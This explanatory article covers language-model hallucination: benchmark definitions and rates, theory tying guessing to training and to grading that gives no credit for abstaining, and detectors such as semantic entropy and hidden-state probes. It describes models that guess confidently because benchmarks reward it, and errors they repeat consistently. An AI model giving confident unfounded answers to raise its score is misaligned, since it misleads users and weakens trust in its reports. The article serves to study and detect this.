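GPT-4o, a model from 2024, took most of these tests, and its results show how much depends on the definition.

| Test | What counts as a hallucination | Rate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's summaries | A summary inconsistent with its article | 1.5% of summaries |
| HalluLens, long answers | A claim that Wikipedia passages do not support | 29% of claims |
| HalluLens, invented things | Treating an invented animal, medicine or business as real | 42% of prompts |
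| HalluLens, short answers | A wrong or unverifiable answer to a question from Wikipedia | 45% of attempted answers |
| SimpleQA | An answer that contradicts the reference | 61% of questions |

The tests' questions also differ in difficulty, so the definitions do not explain the whole range of hallucination rates. But saying that GPT-4o "hallucinates 1.5% of the time" without naming the test would be misleading.

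Language models grade most of these tests, and the graders also make mistakes.

| Judgement | Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA grades | ChatGPT | 298 of 300 |
| Whether a short HalluLens answer is correct | Llama-3.1-70B | 95.6% |
| Whether a model declined to answer | Llama-3.1-70B | 96.7% |
| Whether a model treated an invented thing as real | Llama-3.1-70B | 94.8% |

About 2.8% of HalluLens's automatically generated reference answers were also wrong. Such errors distort results most for models that are rarely wrong. Suppose a grader misjudges 4.4% of right answers and 4.4% of wrong ones. A model that is wrong 45% of the time will get a measured error rate of 45.4%, but a model that is wrong 5% of the time will get 9%, almost double the true rate.

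### Right, wrong and unanswered

A model can reduce its wrong answers by learning more or by answering less. To tell these apart, a tester needs the shares of questions answered correctly ($c$), answered wrongly ($w$) and left unanswered ($u$), which add up to 1. Accuracy is $c$, and the share of wrong answers among attempts is $w/(c+w)$.

The first two rows below are SimpleQA results from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarizes the work by Kalai and colleagues. The other two are from the short-answer test in HalluLens.

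| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30% | 18% | 52% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer Llama was ten points more accurate than its predecessor but gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Looking only at the share of attempted answers that are wrong can also mislead. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than Llama-3.3-70B on that measure, at 48%, but it refused 83% of the questions and answered only 9% correctly.

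*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports another kind of rate, giving GPT-5 an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. At most 61% of GPT-5's answers can have been wrong, so the hallucination rate must be $w/(w+u)$, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. This rate measures how often a model answers when it doesn't know.

The website Live in the Future lists results on the same benchmark for three models from 2026. These figures are provisional because the website is a secondary source and marks the accuracies of the Gemini and Claude models as approximate. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming that every response is right, wrong or a refusal.

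| Model | Right | Reported hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 57% | 50% | about 22% | about 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | about 57% | 36% | about 15% | about 21% |

If the figures are right, GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 by this definition, although it gives fewer wrong answers. It gets more questions right, but it declines to answer an even smaller share of the rest. The three newer models have similar accuracy, yet GPT-5.5 gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4.7.

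### Why training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues try to explain why models guess. The first part of their argument covers initial training, which produces what they call a base model, and the second covers the later stages. The first part does not depend on the transformer architecture or on next-token prediction.

It starts from a classification problem. Half of a collection of statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. A classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job, because a tester can look up the probability that the model gives to each statement and call the statement valid if the probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible errors. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

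$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the rate at which it misclassifies. A model that cannot recognise valid statements will therefore also generate invalid ones.

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their frequency in the training distribution. Standard training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because if the two differed, rescaling the probabilities would fit the data better.

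Suppose a model must state the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true date. Since valid statements make up half of the test, its misclassification rate is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0, and the bound is

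$$2\times0.5-\frac{1}{364}-0\approx99.7\%$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

How often a model faces such questions depends on how many facts are missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a sample are about people whose birthday appears only once, the next statement has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new. A base model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

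The exact theorem is weaker than this rule of thumb. For $N$ training statements, of which a share $s$ are facts seen once, it guarantees with 99% probability that

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ s-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a 20% share of facts seen once, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% for 100 million statements but less than 8% for one million. For 10,000 statements the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

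The theorem also assumes that correct answers follow no pattern, that each fact has only one wording and that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that relaxing the last two assumptions should make hallucination worse. Because error-free data cannot support a false statement, their result covers both the world-based and the training-data definitions. Real data contain myths, which are hallucinations under the first definition but not the second.

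Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although publications tend to appear in many places online. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. Rarity also does not explain errors in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, though the word was in the prompt. The model probably miscounts because it receives multi-letter tokens instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

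### What the grading rewards

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model that is only 1% sure still raises its expected score by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

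A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is $p-L(1-p)$. This is above 0, the score for abstaining, only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The tester sets $L=t/(1-t)$ so that answering is worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$. The last column shows the expected score from answering for a model that is 60% sure.

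| Confidence required, $t$ | Penalty for an error, $L$ | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the version published in *Nature* in 2026.)

A score without an explicit penalty can also reward guessing. Wei and colleagues combine overall accuracy $c$ and accuracy among attempts into an F-score, which simplifies to $2c/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the share of questions the model attempts. An extra guess raises this score whenever the model's confidence is above half its current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so guessing would have raised it whenever the model's confidence was above 19%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in the F-score and describe a fixed penalty as the way to close it.

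Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt such scoring, not just specialised hallucination tests. They tried this on SimpleQA with a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows results under ordinary conditions, with no penalty stated. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the difference between the scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

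| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the remedy | Wrong, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy cut Gemini's wrong answers by two thirds, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, including 0. At a penalty of 0, however, the instructions forbade abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues changed the remedy to have the model choose the better of its two answers. The accuracy gain at that penalty shows that a second attempt helps, not that a model can abstain without lowering its score.

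Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough either. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

The link from benchmarks to hallucinations is also less certain than the arithmetic, because Kalai and colleagues show that common benchmarks reward guessing but don't measure how much this affects what developers do. Some developers evidently resist this incentive. Two Claude 3 models and three Llama 3.1 models declined more than half of the short questions in HalluLens, and OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini although it scored below o4-mini on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. A model also has to judge how serious an error would be, since a wrong elevator capacity can do more harm than a wrong acronym.

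### Whether abstaining makes hallucination avoidable

Several writers have argued that language models will inevitably hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reply that this holds only for well-calibrated base models. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. The bound allows such a program because its probabilities would be far from those of ordinary text, which would make $\delta$ large.

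The example refutes the claim that hallucination is strictly inevitable, but it has little bearing on models that people would want to use for open-ended questions. Kalai and colleagues cite other theorists' proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining would prevent all hallucinations only if models were never confidently wrong. A model that learned a false date from its training data may give that date with confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is more than 90% sure can be wrong in up to 10% of its answers, and raising the threshold to remove those errors also removes correct answers.

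## Can hallucinations be detected while the model answers?

Hallucination benchmarks compare answers with references, but a company has no references for the questions its users will ask. A detector that warns users about doubtful answers therefore needs some other sign of error. Researchers have mainly tried disagreement among several answers to the same question, which anyone who can send prompts can measure, and the model's internal values, which a program can read as the model produces each token.

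### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time someone asks. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the term "confabulations" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D.

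Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Comparing their exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

1. The program asks the model the same question ten times, with sampling switched on.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge this.
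3. It estimates the probability $P(c)$ of each meaning $c$ by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in that group. If the service doesn't reveal these, the group's share of the ten answers works about as well.
4. It computes the entropy over the meanings:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

Suppose that seven of ten answers date the sinking of the Titanic to 1912, two to 1915 and one to 1921. Using shares, the semantic entropy is

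$$-(0.7\ln0.7+0.2\ln0.2+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.80$$

The entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. The tester flags answers to questions whose entropy is above a chosen threshold.

The grouping can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the program treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

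Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from 2023 on five sets of questions. Entropy over the meanings of repeatedly sampled answers detected wrong answers with an average ROC AUC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's last hidden state scored 0.687, so comparing the meanings of sampled answers clearly beat using the model's internal state in this experiment. But the classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset, and later detectors have had many more.

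The main drawback is the extra computation. The model must generate ten extra answers to each question, and the program must compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. This takes nine comparisons (18 entailment judgements) if all ten answers match, and 45 comparisons (up to 90 judgements) if they all differ.

Checking long texts takes even more computation. Farquhar and colleagues checked biographies written by GPT-4 by splitting them into claims, generating questions that each claim might answer, and having GPT-4 answer each question three more times. With two questions per claim, a biography of 30 claims would need 180 extra answers.

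*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that takes less computation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) computes a score from only the token probabilities of a single answer. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the score's results did not differ significantly from those of methods that need several answers. This doesn't prove that the score is equally good, but any detector that takes more computation should have to outperform it.

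### False answers that repeat

If the model answers 1915 all ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had answered 1912 all ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address such errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, which they defined as cases where the model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy distinguished other errors from correct answers with a ROC AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The definition almost guarantees this result, because self-consistent errors have little or no entropy and any correct answer that varies at all looks more suspicious than they do.

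Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads a hidden state. To train one, the tester collects answers, labels each one 1 if it is hallucinated and 0 if it is sound, and records a hidden state $h$ for each. Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best match the labels in

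$$p=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of a hallucination. The language model itself does not change.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and training gave $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1.5$. For an answer with the state (1.2, −0.5), $z$ is 2.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.4, so $p$ is 0.80. For the state (0.3, 0.4), $z$ is −1.3 and $p$ is 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag only the first answer. A tester who wants at most 10% false alarms can instead use labelled answers held out of training to find the score that a tenth of sound answers exceed, and set the threshold there.

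*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) explains that the probe can read the model's state either before the model starts its answer or after it has processed the answer. Reading the state early could prevent a bad answer from appearing.

More complex classifiers seem to add little. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared 12 of them with logistic regression, the method behind the formula above, on three models of about 7 billion parameters. Logistic regression reached a ROC AUC of 0.952 and matched or beat all 12. The average hidden state differed between hallucinated and sound answers, and removing that single direction of difference reduced detection to chance. This makes it doubtful that a detector like LUNA, which typically scored below 0.7, benefits from its clusters and chains.

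However, Lee and colleagues limit their claims to tests with paired examples, and such tests can heavily favour probes. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, gave three models one true and one false answer to each question from a benchmark. Linear probes scored between 0.90 and 1.00, while methods based on repeated answers never exceeded 0.54. Those methods sample the model's own answers to the question, which is the same for both supplied answers, so they cannot tell the two apart. Aiersilan attributes their failure to the design of the test. A fair comparison must use answers the model produced itself.

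### Flagging names and dates in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long factual answers, then used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label each entity, such as a name, date or citation, as supported or not. They gave each token in an entity that entity's label.

The probe reads a late layer and scores each token as the model produces it. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because often only one token is wrong, as in "born in 2002", where the error may lie in the last two digits. Training starts by fitting the probe to every token's label, then gradually shifts weight to the highest-scoring token in each entity.

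Training LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the language model) along with the probe improves detection but can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues therefore recommend a training penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original ones. The table gives ROC AUC for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
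|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on medical answers or mathematics, so their scores there are good evidence that they learned something general. Their lead over semantic entropy on long answers is less conclusive, because semantic entropy was made for single claims and had to be adapted. The lead also depends on the model. On TriviaQA with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy, which takes almost no compute, scored 0.94, while the linear probe scored 0.92.

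The labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling program found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unaltered entities. Labelling entities also misses some falsehoods, since a sentence can pair a real scientist with a real university where she never worked.

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether the probe could stop Llama-3.3-70B from giving hallucinated answers to SimpleQA questions. The program replaced the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Cutting hallucinations substantially also removed about half of the correct answers, a tradeoff they consider impractical for real use.

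### Neurons linked to hallucination

A probe normally uses thousands of numbers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a much smaller set by training a classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in 1,000 remained in each of six models, and about one in 100,000 in Llama-3.3-70B. For that model, the classifier correctly judged 83% of TriviaQA answers and 97% of answers about invented things, compared with 68% and 70% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. For Llama-3.1-8B, though, the classifier correctly judged only 43% of answers about invented things, which was worse than the one using random neurons.

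*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on two models with 4 billion parameters. Detection worked again, reaching a ROC AUC of 0.81 on TriviaQA with nine of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons. The AUC was much higher on biomedical questions (0.97) than on real search queries (0.63).

Of the 22 selected neurons that Cavus and colleagues checked, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selected set, and refitting the classifier on resampled data often selected different ones. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. The selected neurons are therefore useful for detection but, despite their name, are not where hallucination happens. Cavus and colleagues also trained the classifier only on questions that the model got right ten times out of ten or not at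 all, which leaves out those it got right only some of the time.

### When the questions change

A probe learns from past examples, so it may fail on new kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a hidden-state classifier did worse on datasets it had not been trained on. Semantic entropy, by contrast, needs no training. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The drop was less than 0.05 for probes trained on long answers and tested on short ones.

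A classifier that ranks tokens well can still misclassify them if its threshold doesn't fit the data. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) reports token-level tests on Gemma-4-26B, a newer model that sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The classifier with the best ROC AUC lost much of its F1 score on this model because its tuned threshold did not suit every dataset. ROC AUC doesn't show this problem because it is calculated across all thresholds.

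One response is to train probes to predict semantic entropy instead of whether an answer is true. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes linear probes that estimate it from the hidden states of a single answer, which avoids repeated sampling. According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), these probes generalized to new data better than probes trained on true and false labels. But such a probe learns to give a low score to any answer the model would repeat, so, like semantic entropy itself, it is weak at detecting errors the model makes consistently.

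### Scores inflated by word overlap

A detector's ROC AUC also depends on how testers decided which answers were wrong. Many used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it scored below 0.3.

Suppose the question is "Which European country has fado as its national music?" and the reference answer is "Portugal". The answer "Fado is the national music of Portugal" has seven words, one of which matches the reference. Its precision is 1/7 and its recall is 1, which gives a score of 0.25, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference answer to another question is "1 October 1998", the false answer "1 October 1989" matches two of the three words, scores 0.67 and counts as correct.

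Detectors can score well against these labels merely by responding to long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) relabelled answers from two models using GPT-4o mini, which agreed with people much better than ROUGE did. The table gives ROC AUC for Mistral-7B on real search queries.

| Detector | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| EigenScore (variation in hidden states across repeated answers) | 0.87 | 0.67 |
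| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Perplexity's score fell by 31% from its original value. The abstract gives the fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Semantic entropy was the steadiest method, and its average hardly changed for the other model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Even with the better labels, the average length of several answers detected hallucinations fairly well. When the prompt included worked examples, it scored 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Length should therefore be a standard baseline. The problem with ROUGE does not affect the probes of Obeso and colleagues, because their labels came from web searches.

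### Recall or truth?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may strongly associate Barack Obama with Chicago and so answer "Chicago" both when asked where he taught law, which is right, and when asked where he was born, which is wrong because he was born in Honolulu. The internal process could be much the same in both cases.

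To test this, they asked two models for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as associated, meaning it drew on what the model had learned about the person. The table gives ROC AUC for Llama-3-8B.

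| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. The detectors are therefore weakest on the subjects users probably ask about most.

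This result is partly due to how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated errors by their strong dependence on the person's name, which correct answers share, so a detector that relies on this dependence was bound to have trouble telling the two apart. They concede this for attention, but they found the same similarity when they altered the hidden states directly, which is better evidence for their view. Their last-token probe also read only the final layer, whereas Aiersilan mostly found the strongest signal in earlier layers. The score of 0.69 is still well above chance, so the hidden states contain something besides recall.

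*Inside-Out* (2025) gives stronger evidence that models hold information about truth that their answers do not reveal. For 7.2% of questions on average, a model's internal scores ranked a correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that recalling facts limits frontier models more than storing them does. The *Inside-Out* result doesn't refute Cheang and colleagues, because a detector normally has only the answer the model gave, and recognising a single wrong answer is harder than ranking a correct answer above wrong ones.

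### From a score to an alarm

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 answers, it catches 40 of the 50 wrong ones and also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. The share of false alarms is

$$\frac{95}{95+40}\approx70\%$$

The table applies the same detector to models with other error rates.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Wrong answers among those not flagged |
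|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 86% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 70% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 33% | 5.3% |

As models improve, a larger share of the same detector's alarms are false. If a model gets 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4% for half of its alarms to be correct.

This hypothetical detector is better than the best one in the LongFact tests on Llama-3.3-70B, which caught 72% of hallucinated entities at the same false-alarm rate. Long answers also give a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If an answer has 20 correct entities, each with an independent 10% chance of being flagged, the detector will flag at least one of them in 88% of such answers.

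Users would soon learn to ignore such warnings. But a system could use the alarms to choose which answers get a slower check against a search engine. In the case with 50 wrong answers, the 135 flagged answers include 80% of the errors, and checking them would take less than a seventh of the work of checking all 1,000.

### What hidden states add to repeated sampling

Self-consistent errors are the best test of whether hidden states add information, because repeated sampling cannot detect them. Tan and colleagues trained small neural networks on hidden states to recognise these errors. The networks scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.69 to 0.79 on the other dataset.

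The probes may have beaten chance partly because all the errors in the test were consistent while some correct answers varied, so a probe could treat consistency as a sign of error. But treating low semantic entropy as a sign of error would have scored at most 0.64, and every probe did better. Hidden states therefore seem to add information, though not enough to make these errors easy to catch.

Tan and colleagues ran a model's answers through other models and trained probes on those models' hidden states. When Qwen2.5-72B processed the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the ROC AUC on self-consistent errors, the mistakes a model makes every time, rose from 0.83 to 0.87. The best weighting ignored the smaller model's states. The larger model's states apparently contain information about some of the smaller model's self-consistent errors.

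People without access to a commercial model's weights can also check its answers by passing them through an open model and probing that model's states. In the experiments by Obeso and colleagues, probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in ROC AUC when they were applied to another model's text. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the model being probed lacked the necessary facts. The method is therefore likely to work least well on the strongest commercial models.

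Probes need very little computation. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that scoring takes under half a millisecond once a separate model has read the answer. A probe attached to the answering model doesn't need that extra reading. Labeling the training data takes more work. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 answers, many of which needed web searches to label, and a new kind of question may require more labels and a new threshold. Repeated sampling needs no labels and works with any service that returns text, but it requires generating ten extra answers for every question.
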